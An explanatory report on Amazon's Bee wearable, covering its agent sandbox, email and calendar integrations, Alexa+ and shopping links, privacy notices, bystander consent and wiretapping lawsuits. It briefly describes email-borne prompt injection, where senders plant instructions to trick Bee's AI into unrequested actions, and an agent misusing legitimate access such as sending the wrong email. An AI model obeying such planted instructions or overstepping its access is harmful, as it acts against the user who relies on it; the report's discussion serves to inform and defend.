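The most important gap in the Bee assessment may be the features added later. Trail of Bits recommended separate audits of the agent sandbox and the integrations once Bee enabled them for regular users. The agent is software that carries out tasks for the user, and the sandbox is a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach. Encryption offers little help if an agent misuses access it legitimately has, such as by sending the wrong email. Korshakov said that Bee had tried several ways of restraining agents and that only sandboxing had worked. He compared it to the way a brain cannot stop the heart at will.

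The integrations are Bee's links to other services. Some email and calendar links existed before the assessment, so the recommendation may refer to newer links, or to older ones that Bee was moving into the protected system. Amazon has been selling integrations as a main benefit of Bee Pro since 15 October. It is unclear whether anyone has carried out the recommended audits, which would be especially useful for links such as the one to Amazon.com, where some information has to leave the protected system for the feature to work.

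## How Bee suggests tasks and answers through Alexa+

In Bee Pro, Bee suggests tasks, while the Alexa+ connection lets the user ask Alexa for information that Bee holds, such as a meeting summary. Amazon describes Bee preparing work for the user and Alexa reading out Bee's notes, but it has not shown Alexa carrying out a task from Bee's list.

### From a promise to a draft

Suppose a subscriber has connected Gmail and Google Calendar, and ends a meeting by saying, "I'll email you the budget on Thursday, and let's go over it next Tuesday at ten." Bee transcribes this and identifies the speaker. Amazon says that after the meeting, Bee can list the action items, draft the follow-up email and create the calendar invitation. Outlook should work much the same way, since Amazon lists it with the two Google services and mentions no difference.

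The spoken sentence omits details Bee needs. Bee might find the colleague's email address in earlier messages or in Google Contacts, one of the Pioneer's original connections. It also has to determine which day "next Tuesday" means, which people disagree about. The budget is a file, and Amazon doesn't describe Bee attaching files. The user will probably get a draft that saves some typing but still needs an attachment and a careful read.

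It is unclear when the user has to approve these actions, because neither Amazon's October announcement nor its January update describes a confirmation step. In October, Amazon wrote that Bee can "draft follow-up emails", and a draft normally waits until someone sends it. But in January, Zollo wrote that Bee can draft the email, create the invitation "and handle it for you", which could mean that Bee sends them too. The January update also calls these "suggested actions", which implies that the user can decline them.

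Calendar invitations need more care than email drafts because calendar services usually email everyone on an event's guest list. If Bee creates an invitation with the colleague already on it, the colleague may hear about the meeting before the user has checked the date. New subscribers could find out whether Bee does this by making a test promise to a friend.

Checking a message before sending it also guards against Bee confusing who said what. Without that check, Bee could write to the colleague from the user's account, promising a budget that the colleague had offered to send.

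Bee can also suggest tasks from email. It describes its mail link as a tool that "finds what's important in your email and suggests actionable follow-ups". If the colleague writes on Friday to ask where the budget is, Bee could suggest a reply even if it missed the original promise. Anyone with the user's address can therefore send text to Bee's AI, including instructions meant to trick it into doing something the user never asked for. AI agents that read email are known to be vulnerable to this, which is one reason to want the separate audit of integrations that Trail of Bits recommended.

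Bee says the calendar link lets users "see continuity and context" in their days. The link presumably helps Bee match a conversation to the meeting where it took place.

### What users can ask Alexa

Amazon gives three examples of what a user can ask for once Bee and Alexa+ are connected: a meeting summary, the to-do list, and the name of a book a friend suggested. Bee's home page has two sample questions, "What are my Bee insights from yesterday?" and "What are my Bee to-dos?"

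Both sample questions include the word "Bee", probably because Alexa has its own task list. Amazon's *Managing Reminders and Tasks with Alexa+* explains that customers can ask "What's on my task list?" to hear the reminders and to-dos they have given Alexa. When a reminder is due, Alexa announces it and sends a notification to the customer's phone. An Echo Show, an Echo speaker with a screen, can display the list all day.

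There is no sign that Bee's to-dos join this list. If they don't, Alexa won't mention the budget on Thursday unless the user asks for their Bee to-dos. The user can get around this by listening to those to-dos and then saying, "Remind me to send the budget on Thursday." That takes a few seconds, but the user, who bought Bee to help them remember things, has to remember to do it.

Calendar events may reach Alexa more easily. Amazon's *Manage Your Calendar with Alexa+* describes how Alexa warns customers about clashing appointments and, if they opt in, announces upcoming events on an Echo of their choice. If Bee adds a meeting to a Google calendar that the user has also linked to Alexa, Alexa should be able to announce it like any other calendar entry, even without a connection between Bee and Alexa+.

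### Whether Alexa can act on Bee's information

Every published example of Bee's connection to Alexa+ is a request for information. Neither Amazon nor any reviewer has shown Alexa+ ordering an item from a Bee to-do list, sending an email that Bee drafted or marking a Bee task as done.

Amazon describes the Alexa+ link as providing access to Bee's notes and the Amazon.com link as providing product recommendations, although its October announcement introduces the two together as a way to "remember, find, and buy what you need". In January, Amazon said that a link between Alexa+ and Oura, which makes a health-tracking ring, would let customers "keep track of and act on" their health information. In the Bee announcement, it promises only "hands-free access". The difference may only be in the marketing, but buyers should not assume that Alexa can do more with Bee than Amazon has said.

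Alexa+ can place orders. Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+* lists commands for searching the shop, adding items to the cart, checking out, reordering and canceling. A customer can ask whether a food contains peanuts or compare two brands of running shoes, then order by saying "Buy [product name] now".

A Bee user can go from a remark to a purchase in two steps. They ask Alexa for their Bee to-dos, hear that they meant to buy dish soap, and tell Alexa to buy dish soap. This would work even if Alexa could only read Bee's list aloud, because the user names the product again. Saying "order the second thing on that list" might also work, since Alexa+ can handle follow-up questions, but Amazon has not demonstrated this with Bee.

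The two-step route is slower, but having to name the product gives people a chance to notice that Bee misunderstood or that they have changed their mind. People often say they need things without meaning to buy them, and Bee sometimes mishears. If Alexa could order straight from the list, it would need some other check, such as reading back the item and the price.

Alexa+ can do more than shop. In a test by Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organization, it easily scheduled a Google Calendar event that repeats on the first and third Tuesday of each month. The reviewer also tried Alexa+ with Uber and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. At the time of the test, it also supported Ticketmaster and Thumbtack, which finds local tradespeople.

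Amazon has been adding to this list. Digital Trends, a technology news site, reported in July that Lyft and Priceline were among the first companies due to test a new way of connecting their services to Alexa+. Amazon was also introducing a wallet that pays with a customer's saved payment method. Both were still in preview at the time. Amazon already has, or is building, most of what it would need to let Alexa book a table at a restaurant that a friend recommended in a conversation Bee picked up.

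### One memory for the speaker and the shop

Amazon has combined Rufus, its former AI shopping assistant, with Alexa, and calls the version in its store Alexa for Shopping. Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* describes a single assistant "with shared memory and personalized preferences". Conversations carry over between Amazon's shopping site and app, Echo devices, the Alexa app and website, Fire tablets and Fire TV, so someone who asks an Echo speaker about tents can continue the conversation in the shopping app.

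The memory is tied to the profile the customer is using. The assistant's features still depend on where the customer uses it. A customer who asks for a timer in the store, for example, may have to go to the Alexa app or website. Amazon says the store version can "automate deal-finding, cart-building, and routine purchases", using what it has learned about the customer.

Amazon does not explain whether the memory Alexa shares with the shop includes what it reads out from Bee. Suppose a user connects Bee to Alexa+ but not to Amazon.com, because they don't want their conversations to affect what they see in the shop. If they ask for their Bee to-dos and Alexa reads out "look at strollers", that to-do might still enter the shared memory.

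Amazon may have prevented this, for instance by keeping Bee's answers out of the shared memory. If it hasn't, connecting Alexa+ could let some of Bee's information reach the shop even if the user never turns on the link for product recommendations. Subscribers who are concerned about this can ask Amazon before they connect Alexa+, or leave both connections off.

On the same help page, Amazon advises customers who don't want their sensitive personal data used for the purposes in its privacy notice to "not share it with Alexa". Someone typing a question can leave that data out, but the advice is harder to follow with Bee, because a person who asks for yesterday's insights doesn't know what the answer contains until Alexa has read it out.

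### What stays in Alexa's history

Bee deletes the audio of conversations, but that rule does not apply to requests made to Alexa. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, when a customer speaks to an Echo, the device sends a recording of the request to Amazon's cloud, where Amazon also transcribes it. A Bee user who asks a speaker, "What did the doctor say about my blood test?" therefore creates a new recording, and the question reveals something private whether or not Alexa can answer it.

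Customers can delete these records by hand or choose one of three automatic settings.

| Setting | Voice recordings | Transcripts and typed requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Delete after 18 months** | 18 months after the last request in a chat | Same |
| **Delete after 3 months** | 3 months after the last request in a chat | Same |
| **Don't save recordings** | Deleted once Alexa has processed the request | 30 days after the last interaction in a chat |

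Even the strictest setting leaves the words of the question in Alexa's history for a month, unless the customer deletes them sooner.

It is less clear what happens to Alexa's answer, which would contain Bee's summary. The deletion settings cover the customer's voice recordings, their transcripts and typed requests. But Alexa also groups related requests into chats so that customers can "go back to review the recommendations Alexa provided". Alexa must therefore keep at least some of its answers, and it could well keep a Bee summary too, though Amazon's explanation does not mention Bee.

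After a customer deletes a chat, Amazon may still keep records of products they searched for, actions Alexa took and "other information related to your requests", a phrase broad enough to include a Bee summary. Bee promised Pioneer owners that deletions would be "permanent and immediate". Even if that is true within Bee, a copy of a summary may remain in Alexa.

Amazon uses conversations with Alexa to train its AI models. It also has people review what it calls "an extremely small sample" of them, sometimes checking Alexa's responses as well as the customer's requests. Bee promises not to give Amazon access to a user's data unless the user chooses to share it, and connecting Alexa+ presumably counts as sharing whatever the user then asks for. Amazon may exclude Bee's answers from training and human review, but it has not said so.

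When a customer gives an Alexa chat a thumbs-down, Amazon keeps a copy of the transcript and other information related to the feedback. If Alexa reads out a summary that is both embarrassing and wrong, reporting the mistake this way might therefore lead Amazon to keep the summary.

Subscribers could ask Alexa a harmless question about Bee, then check whether the answer appears in their history under Alexa Privacy in the Alexa app. If it does, Alexa keeps such answers, but even if it doesn't, Amazon might still hold a copy that subscribers cannot see.

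### Who else at home can hear or ask

Bee says it designed its service for one person, partly to protect that person's privacy. But an Echo usually sits in a shared room, where everyone within earshot hears it read out a meeting summary.

When a customer joins Alexa+, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible Echo devices, which lets people continue a conversation without saying "Alexa" again. A housemate who hears the first part of a meeting summary could then ask what else happened, and Alexa might answer unless it checks who is speaking.

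Alexa can check who is speaking with Voice ID, which learns what a person sounds like and can give them their own results. AARP, the American organization for older people, says this helps users "keep stuff separate from others in the household". Users can set it up by saying, "Alexa, learn my voice." Alexa+ already lets each person with a profile link their own calendar accounts, next to a shared family calendar, and Amazon could handle Bee the same way.

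Amazon has not said whether it does. It is also unclear what happens if Alexa doesn't recognize the voice, or if the owner has never set up Voice ID. Alexa might refuse to answer, or it might treat anyone who asks for "my Bee to-dos" as the owner. Then a curious husband could hear that his wife needs to book a restaurant for his surprise party. The consequences could be much worse for someone who has talked to a friend about leaving an abusive partner.

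Users should still be cautious with Voice ID, because a feature that personalizes answers does not have to identify speakers as strictly as one that controls access, and close relatives can sound alike. Voice ID also doesn't work with the most private setting for recordings. If a customer chooses not to save any, Amazon deletes their Voice ID. A Bee user may therefore have to choose between leaving fewer recordings with Amazon and helping Alexa tell them apart from the rest of the household.

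Someone else could also see Bee-related requests through the Alexa history. Customers can review past requests on an Echo Show as well as in the Alexa app, so a question about Bee could later be visible on a kitchen screen. Amazon does not mention a PIN or any other check on who is looking in its explanation of these controls.

People who live alone have less to worry about, except when they have guests. Others could use headphones and ask their questions in the Alexa app, if the connection works there. They could also open Amazon's Bee app, which has the same summaries and to-dos and doesn't read them aloud.

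### Early experience of the connection

There seem to be no published tests of Bee with Alexa+ yet. The dated customer reviews on Bee's home page don't cover the connection, because the most recent is from 13 October, two days before Amazon announced it. They suggest that some people value the reminders. One user says that Bee catches "commitments, follow-ups, ideas" that might otherwise get lost, and another, who has ADHD, says it has made them less forgetful. However, Bee chose which reviews to display, and none of them mentions how often a suggested task was wrong.

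Siegler praises the Frontier mainly for its simplicity. He thinks the failed Humane Pin was "roughly ten times too complicated" and prefers a device with a single button. Asking Alexa could suit someone with that taste because it needs no button, but it could also complicate things if the user has to remember which of two to-do lists a task is on.

For now, the best guide is how well each service works separately. Alexa+ did well in Consumer Reports' calendar test, while TechCrunch found Bee's summaries better than its transcripts. Amazon's example of the friend's book would be a good first test because speech recognition often gets titles and authors' names wrong. An otherwise correct summary can still have the wrong title, and the user couldn't tell from the way Alexa reads it out.

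## How conversations become product suggestions

According to Amazon's October announcement, once a Bee Pro subscriber turns on the Amazon.com connection, Bee can "surface items you mention before you forget", and matching products appear on the Amazon homepage and in Bee's mobile and desktop apps.

Amazon has announced product suggestions from Bee, but its description does not include Bee filling a cart or placing an order by itself. Eric Hal Schwartz's TechRadar opinion piece, *Amazon wants you to wear an AI that remembers your conversations*, lists "buying things from Amazon" among the actions that can follow from a recorded conversation. That is true in the sense that a customer can buy what Bee suggests.

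It is less clear what Bee will suggest. Amazon refers to items the user mentions, but Bee's home page describes using "insights from your life to suggest shopping items you might need". Dotson (2026), in *Amazon debuts two new AI wearable devices that can listen to conversations*, refers to "items and shopping preferences". The home page's wording would allow Bee to remind someone to buy dish soap after they say they need it, but also to guess that someone who has complained about their back for a month might need a new chair, even if they never talked about furniture.

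### From a remark to a product listing

Amazon says the Frontier can help by "simply ensuring you purchase the dish soap you said you'd buy". This example comes from its description of the device, not of the shopping link, and an ordinary reminder could do the same thing.

Suppose a subscriber has turned on the Amazon.com connection and says at dinner, "We're out of dish soap. I'll get some tomorrow." The table shows the steps from that remark to a product listing. Documented steps are those Amazon or Bee has described, and inferred steps are those the feature seems to need in order to work. A detail counts as undisclosed if it doesn't appear in Amazon's description of the connection, on Bee's home page or in the privacy notice.

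| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Transcription** | Bee turns the remark into text and deletes the audio | Documented |
| **Recognition** | Software picks out dish soap as something the user wants | Inferred |
| **Search** | Software turns the remark into a product search | Inferred |
| **Transfer** | Information reaches Amazon's shopping systems | Inferred, form undisclosed |
| **Selection** | Amazon chooses a brand, size and seller | Inferred, criteria undisclosed |
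| **Display** | A listing appears on the homepage or in Bee's apps | Documented, timing undisclosed |
| **Purchase** | The user buys the soap or ignores the listing | Inferred from the lack of any announced automatic purchase |

Recognizing when a user needs a product may be the hardest step. "My sister loves that dish soap" and "I'm never buying that dish soap again" both mention the product, but neither is a reason to suggest it. Bee also sometimes confuses speakers, so it could suggest soap to a host after a dinner guest mentions having run out at home.

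Amazon already has software for the search step in another feature, Interests. A customer writes a description such as "brewing tools and gadgets for coffee lovers", and Amazon looks for new products, restocks and deals that match it. Amazon says large language models turn this everyday wording into queries that an ordinary search engine can process. If someone asks for skincare from "premium brands", for example, the model supplies the brand names.

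Bee may use a different method, but its users give up the control that customers have when they deliberately write an Interests description and can edit it later. With Bee, software has to write the description from a conversation that was probably about something else.

Even a correct suggestion can arrive too late. If the subscriber buys dish soap at a supermarket on the way home, Amazon has no record of the purchase. Bee might pick up a mention of it in a later conversation, but it is unclear whether it would then withdraw the suggestion. An outdated suggestion for dish soap hardly matters, but continued suggestions for cribs after a miscarriage would be upsetting.

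### What leaves Bee's protected system

Amazon's ordinary shopping systems, not Bee's protected servers, generate the shopping homepage. To show a particular customer dish soap, those systems almost certainly need data identifying at least the product and the customer, but neither Amazon's description nor Bee's home page specifies what they receive.

| What might leave | In the dish-soap example | What the shop would learn |
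|---|---|---|
| **A product name** | "Dish soap" | The customer may want dish soap |
| **An insight** | "Forgets household shopping when work is busy" | A habit and a possible cause |
| **A transcript** | The dinner conversation | Everything that Bee transcribed |

Bee most likely sends the shop a product name or a short search, because the shop needs nothing more. Sending whole transcripts would also defeat the purpose of the protected system. Bee's reference to "insights from your life" doesn't necessarily mean that the insights leave that system. Bee could work out inside it that a user might need a chair, then send the shop only the word "chair".

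A product name can still reveal a great deal if the product is a pregnancy test, a walking frame or a book about divorce. A customer who searches Amazon for one of these has chosen to type the words, whereas a Bee user may have been confiding in a friend. If several people in a household share an Amazon account, one of them could learn the secret from the suggestions on the homepage.

Suggestions in Bee's own apps could be more private, because Bee could request dish-soap listings from the shop without identifying the customer. There is no sign that Amazon does this, or that subscribers can keep suggestions in Bee's apps and off the homepage.

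It is also unclear how long the shop keeps what it receives. In January, Amazon said customers could delete their personal data, including transcripts and summaries, at any time. That promise predates the shopping link and may cover only what Bee itself holds.

Disconnecting Bee should stop new suggestions, but it may not remove information the shop already has. When a customer opens a suggested listing, the visit also becomes part of their ordinary shopping data, since Amazon's privacy notice lists viewed products among the information the company collects automatically. A customer who looked at the dish soap, then disconnected Bee and deleted the dinner conversation, would probably still have the soap in their browsing history. Amazon could keep recommending similar products because of that visit.

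A written deletion rule would help. According to BGR, US authorities fined Amazon $25 million in 2023 for keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely. This is a reason not to assume that Amazon deletes data when customers would expect it to, though the case did not involve Bee.

Several other details of the connection remain undisclosed:

- whether Bee looks for products only in new conversations, or also in those from before the user turned the connection on
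- whether it uses connected email, photos and health data as well as speech
- whether it leaves out sensitive subjects such as pregnancy, illness and debt
- whether companies can pay to have their products suggested
- whether Amazon tells the user which remark led to a suggestion

Subscribers may find some answers in Bee's help center. Bee's *Topic FAQs* lists a page on privacy and security, and Bee's FAQ about joining Amazon refers to a page on the Bee Pro subscription.

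### What it means to "choose to share"

Bee promises to keep users' data from Amazon, except for data they choose to share. Users who turn on the Amazon.com connection are choosing to share data, so the feature doesn't contradict the promise.

A subscriber who turns on the Amazon.com connection agrees to share information from conversations that haven't happened yet, whereas people who send a photo or forward an email usually know what they are sharing. Someone might turn on the connection in October with dish soap in mind, then talk to a friend in December about leaving their husband. Unless Bee filters out that subject or asks again, the earlier choice could cover that conversation too.

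Bee could reduce the problem by asking for approval before it sends anything. For example, it could show the user a list at the end of each day, such as "dish soap, printer ink, birthday card", and send only the items they tap. This would take a few seconds and let users catch many of Bee's mistakes. But it would make the feature less convenient, and people might soon stop reading the list. Amazon has not described a step like this.

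The promise also doesn't define "Amazon". A subscriber may think they are sharing a product name only with the shop, but the privacy notice uses "Amazon" to mean Amazon.com and its affiliates. The notice doesn't set separate rules for product names that come from Bee, so a shared name may be used beyond the shop, depending on what else the notice allows.

### The two privacy notices

Amazon last updated its general notice, which has replaced Bee's own, on 30 June 2026. Bee may have adopted the notice later, but Amazon wrote this version more than three months before announcing the shopping link.

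The left column below relies on BGR's summary, which may omit parts of the older notice.

| | Bee's notice, September 2025 | Amazon's notice, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Bee | Amazon services that refer to the notice |
| **Product recommendations** | Not mentioned by BGR | Allowed |
| **Advertising** | Had "shared" limited data with advertisers | Allows interest-based ads and some sharing with ad companies |
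| **Selling data** | Had not "sold" any in the previous 12 months | Amazon is "not in the business of selling" it |
| **AI** | Allowed sharing with outside AI services | Allows use in developing generative AI |

Under the older notice, Bee also shared data for advertising, so that users would "receive more useful and relevant ads" and "to measure their effectiveness", as quoted by BGR. Amazon's current notice uses almost the same words about giving ad companies information to help them show people Amazon's own ads. Bee was probably doing something similar, such as advertising its wristband on other websites and checking whether the ads worked. BGR does not report that Bee gave advertisers transcripts, which would be much more alarming.

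The bigger change is that Bee's users now come under a notice that was written for a shop and allows ads based on their apparent interests.

A recommendation and an ad can look almost identical on Amazon, but another company pays for the ad. Amazon says it does not use information that personally identifies a customer to display interest-based ads. An interest in dish soap doesn't identify someone the way a name or an email address would, so this rule alone wouldn't keep product names from Bee out of advertising.

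A soap company could pay to reach people who may need soap, and Amazon could choose which customers see the ad without giving the company their names. The notice also says that Amazon does not share specific shopping actions, such as purchases and searches, with ad companies. A product name from Bee resembles a search, but it is unclear whether Amazon treats it as one. No document shows that Amazon uses Bee's information for ads, but the notice does not rule it out. A specific promise from Amazon not to do so would resolve the uncertainty.

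### When Amazon has permission but no key

How far Amazon can use the permissions in its notice depends on where the information is. While a transcript stays inside the protected system, the shop cannot base an ad on it. Bee's software can still search the text for products, so "Amazon cannot read your conversations" doesn't rule out Amazon's software drawing commercial conclusions from them. For example, the software could find the dish soap in the dinner conversation without any employee seeing the transcript.

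If the name "dish soap" leaves the protected system, that system no longer limits what Amazon can do with it. The user's protection then depends on Amazon's notice and any specific promises about the connection. In principle, Amazon could also use the name to develop its AI models.

Before the October launch, Bee's App Store privacy label listed location, contact information, identifiers and diagnostics as data the app might link to a user's identity. Transcripts were not listed, as one would expect if Bee cannot read them. Apple requires developers to describe their apps' data practices on these labels, so a new entry for purchases or user content could indicate what the shopping link collects.

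People who used Bee before the change may have some extra protection. In its notice, Amazon promises that it will never, "without the consent of affected customers", make its practices materially less protective of information it collected in the past. It also says customer information from a business it buys generally remains subject to the promises in the earlier privacy notice.

A Pioneer owner could therefore argue that Bee's old commitments still apply to last year's conversations. But both of Amazon's promises have an exception for consent, and Amazon might say the owner consented by turning on the Amazon.com connection. An owner with a long history in Bee has more reason than a new customer to ask whether the connection uses old conversations.

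### What Amazon already knows about shoppers

Bee's information joins a system that already holds a lot of data about most regular customers. Amazon says it personalizes shopping using purchase history, searches, saved lists, product reviews and conversations with Alexa for Shopping. For example, a customer who often buys non-dairy milk may see other non-dairy products, and one who adds seeds to a list may see companion plants.

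Amazon already uses conversations with Alexa to suggest products. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer tells Alexa on an Echo Show that their sourdough starter needs feeding every 12 hours, and Alexa for Shopping can then suggest flour and fermentation tools. The Bee connection extends this to conversations with other people, so a suggestion could come from something a Bee user told a neighbor rather than something they chose to tell Alexa.

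That difference could make Bee's information less reliable as well as more private. Amazon calls shopping history one of the most useful sources for recommendations because the details "come directly from your choices", but a customer who mentions flour may only be making small talk. A remark can also reveal a need before the customer has searched for anything. If Bee can distinguish such remarks from small talk, it could give Amazon information that shopping history cannot.

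Customers can see part of their profile on the About You page, where they can edit details and remove information they don't want Amazon to use for personalization. They reach it in the Amazon shopping app by opening the Me tab, tapping their name and choosing About You. They can also ask Alexa for Shopping, "What do you know about me?" It is unclear whether details from Bee will appear on the page.

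Amazon offers several other controls, most of which predate the Bee connection.

| Control | What it does | Likely effect on Bee's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| **Amazon.com connection** | Links Bee to the shop | Turning it off should stop new ones |
| **About You** | Shows and edits personal details | Unclear |
| **Improve Your Recommendations** | Stops Amazon from using a chosen item for recommendations | May help after the user has viewed or bought the item |
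| **Browsing history** | Lets customers edit the record of what they viewed | Removes a visit, but perhaps not the original suggestion |
| **Your Ads Privacy Choices** | Adjusts personalized advertising | Probably affects ads only |
| **Data Privacy Queries** | Handles requests to access or delete personal information | Could show or remove what the shop received |

The simplest control is leaving the connection off, because information that never reaches the shop doesn't need correcting there. The button on the Bee device acts earlier, by switching off the microphones. A user who wants the shopping suggestions can press it before discussing something private, but has to remember to do so.

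Removing a detail from personalization doesn't necessarily delete it, and Amazon says it usually keeps a copy of the earlier version when customers update their account information. Someone who wants the information deleted would need to ask Amazon, which offers deletion to the extent that the law requires.

Requesting a copy of their data from Amazon may be more useful to subscribers at first. If the data lists an interest in dish soap and the subscriber has never searched for it on Amazon, they will have a good idea of what information left Bee. If the data doesn't mention dish soap, the result may be less conclusive, because the copy might not include everything Amazon has inferred. The right to request this data also varies by US state, so some subscribers may see only what Amazon chooses to show them.

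## What other people in the conversation have agreed to

A Bee owner accepts Amazon's terms and decides whether to turn on the Amazon.com connection, but the owner's friends, colleagues and children do neither and may not know the device is on.

Jeff Williams, a former AWS security engineer and now chief information security officer at Sigma360, raised this problem the day after the launch. Bishop reported on 16 October that Williams objected to the consent prompt and the indicator light on the Frontier and the Eclipse because they reach only the wearer, not the other people whose words Bee captures. TechRadar later raised a separate question, whether owners want Bee to know so much about them.

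Amazon replied that Bee has safeguards, including automatic shutoff and reminders for users to ask permission.

Bee's automatic shutoff depends on silence. It helps if the owner forgets about the device in a quiet room and people come in later, but it doesn't help someone in the middle of a conversation, because their talking keeps Bee on.

The reminders rely on the owner to ask for consent. If the owner asks, the other person has a real choice, but Amazon describes no step in which Bee checks that anyone agreed. In its reply, Amazon therefore explains how a considerate owner can get consent but does not answer Williams's point that the other person may never be asked.

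### What the light and the prompt do

A friend across a café table might notice the Frontier's light, but a sleeve could cover it, and the friend may not know what it means. The Eclipse has a similar light on the back of the phone, which is probably hidden when the phone lies face up on the table.

During a phone call, the person at the other end depends entirely on the prompt that reminds the owner to ask permission. Amazon's description of this prompt begins "As with all Bee devices", so the prompt doesn't seem to be limited to the Eclipse. The description mentions only calls, so it is unclear whether an owner who presses the button in a café also sees a prompt. A Frontier owner would presumably have to look at their phone to see the prompt.

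### How people feel about wearables that listen

*Mind the Gap* (2026) examined a similar device, camera glasses, by surveying 293 people as bystanders and 232 as wearers about six imagined situations. Neither group considered an LED light adequate protection, and 65–90% of the bystanders said they would take defensive action. Concern was highest about strangers in gyms and hospitals.

The survey also found that wearers underestimated the effect on other people's privacy, particularly in social and commercial settings, and were less willing to offer protection than bystanders were to ask for it. That is a problem for Amazon's reply, which relies on the wearer's judgment. Bee has no camera, so people may object to it less, especially in a gym, but a wristband is easier to overlook than glasses pointed at one's face.

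A smaller survey found more openness. *REMORA* (2026), a paper about a voice-based memory assistant, reports that 46 of 50 participants were at least slightly concerned about privacy, but 32 answered "yes" or "maybe" to an assistant that listens with consent, and 38 were neutral or comfortable about wearing one. Counting "maybe" with "yes" may overstate support, and participants were imagining themselves as users, not as bystanders. The paper concludes that people worry more about control over the record than about the listening itself. That would give bystanders more reason than users to object, since someone else controls the record.

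*Black Mirror?* (2026) analyzed public comments in two languages about AI lifelogging wearables. Some commenters welcomed the devices as memory aids, or suggested them for nursing homes, kindergartens and discussions at school. These places are full of people who didn't choose the device, some of whom would be too young or too ill to give meaningful consent.

None of these studies asked people who had spent time around a Bee owner. But researchers testing similar devices have set a stricter rule than Bee's. In *Before You Say It* (2026), 14 people wore an always-on smartwatch for seven to ten days. Like Bee, the system transcribed speech and then deleted the audio. It also removed identifying details such as names. The researchers still told the wearers to inform the people around them and get their consent before each interaction.

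*Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (2026) recommends visible recording indicators and detailed opt-outs for bystanders. Bee has an indicator, but Amazon has not announced an opt-out that bystanders can use.

### Whose permission the law requires

US federal law generally lets someone intercept a conversation if one party to it consents, and a Bee owner taking part can be that party. Bleicher and Landis (2026) write in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that this consent does not protect someone who intercepts a conversation in order to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. Most states also accept one person's consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*, which gives Texas and New York as examples. Federal law does not override stricter state laws.

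An owner in a Texas café can therefore usually let Bee transcribe a chat with two friends without asking them. If the owner leaves the device on the table and goes to buy coffee, nobody still in the conversation has consented to the transcription.

California and Washington require everyone's consent for private conversations. The table gives the likely position for an owner who is taking part.

| Conversation | Texas | California | Washington |
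|---|---|---|---|
| **Private talk at home** | Owner's consent | Everyone's consent | Everyone's consent |
| **Loud talk in a busy café** | Owner's consent | Often the owner's consent | Often the owner's consent |
| **Private cell phone call** | Owner's consent | Everyone's consent | Everyone's consent |

California's rule is less strict in a café because it covers only confidential communications. Justia's *CA Penal Code § 632* (2024) excludes conversations that people may reasonably expect others to overhear. A quiet talk in a corner booth could still be confidential. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500, up to a year in jail, or both.

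California has a separate rule for calls involving a cell phone, which applies even if the conversation isn't confidential (Counsel Stack, *California § 632.7*, 2026). The law firm Paul Hastings says the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to people on the call as well as to outsiders. An Eclipse owner in California may therefore need permission to transcribe a call about holiday plans, even if they could transcribe the same discussion in a noisy café without permission.

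In Washington, people can consent to being recorded without saying yes. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 9.73.030 Intercepting, recording, or divulging private communication*, it is enough for one person to announce effectively to everyone else that they are about to record or transmit the conversation. An owner could say, "My Bee is on and it's taking notes." An owner who records the conversation must record the announcement too, so they would have to press the button before speaking. It is unclear whether a transcript of the announcement would satisfy that requirement once Bee has deleted the audio. WashingtonLawHelp's *Recording someone* adds that people can record without express consent in public spaces where nobody has an expectation of privacy.

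### Whether a transcript counts as a recording

Amazon could argue that Bee doesn't record anyone, because it turns speech into text and deletes the audio. Whether this argument succeeds depends on the wording of each law.

California's rule on confidential conversations forbids using an electronic device to "eavesdrop upon or record" them, and eavesdropping doesn't require a stored recording. Washington's law covers people who "intercept, or record" a conversation using a device designed to record or transmit it. Bee appears to transmit speech to a server before deleting it, so deleting the audio may not help much under either law.

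The argument fits California's cell phone rule better, because that rule applies to someone who "intentionally records" a call. A court might still decide that a written copy of nearly everything a person said is a record of the call. Amazon's announcement uses the word "recording" in describing the prompt, which would not help Amazon's case.

Another part of California's privacy law covers intercepting communications in transit. O'Connell, who runs a consultancy for wealth management firms, argues in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that a service can break this law without storing audio because "Transcription is the interception." This is O'Connell's own reading of the law, not a judge's.

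In a case against Meta, however, the judge rejected the theory that capturing data to analyze it later counts as trying to learn its contents in transit, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. That reasoning would apply better to a service that saves a recording and transcribes it overnight than to Bee, which transcribes speech as it arrives. No court seems to have decided the question for a wearable that keeps only text.

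### The lawsuits so far

There seem to be no lawsuits over Bee's transcripts yet. The closest major case is against Otter, a service that transcribes online meetings. Judge Eumi Lee let the main federal and California wiretapping claims go ahead on 13 August 2026, along with claims under Illinois's biometric data law, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

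Justin Brewer, the lead plaintiff in the case against Otter, was in the position of a Bee owner's friend. Brewer never had an Otter account, O'Connell writes, but another participant's Otter software captured Brewer on a call. Otter tells its customers to "make sure you have the necessary permissions", much as Bee prompts its owners, but that was not enough to get the case dismissed.

Otter also argued that it was only a tool of the customer who had invited it. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the judge found it plausible that Otter had used conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing AI models. The plaintiffs could therefore argue that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper.

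The judge ruled only that the plaintiffs had described a plausible case, not that Otter had broken the law, and dismissed other claims, including those about unauthorized computer access, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). The judge found it too vague to call a conversation "sensitive", so the invasion-of-privacy claims survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider.

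Other cases have had mixed results. The table's entries for SoundHound, Granola and Google come from Bleicher and Landis. The rest come from Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025), Holland & Knight (2026) and Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*.

| Defendant | What the plaintiffs allege | Latest known position |
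|---|---|---|
| **ConverseNow** | Its AI captured a caller's details during a pizza order | California claims allowed in August 2025 |
| **RingCentral and Heartland Dental** | AI transcribed calls to dental clinics | Federal wiretap claim dismissed in January 2026 |
| **Google** | Gemini analyzed private messages and meetings by default | Dismissed in July 2026, then amended |
| **Granola** | Its notetaker transcribes meetings without appearing in them | Filed in July 2026 |
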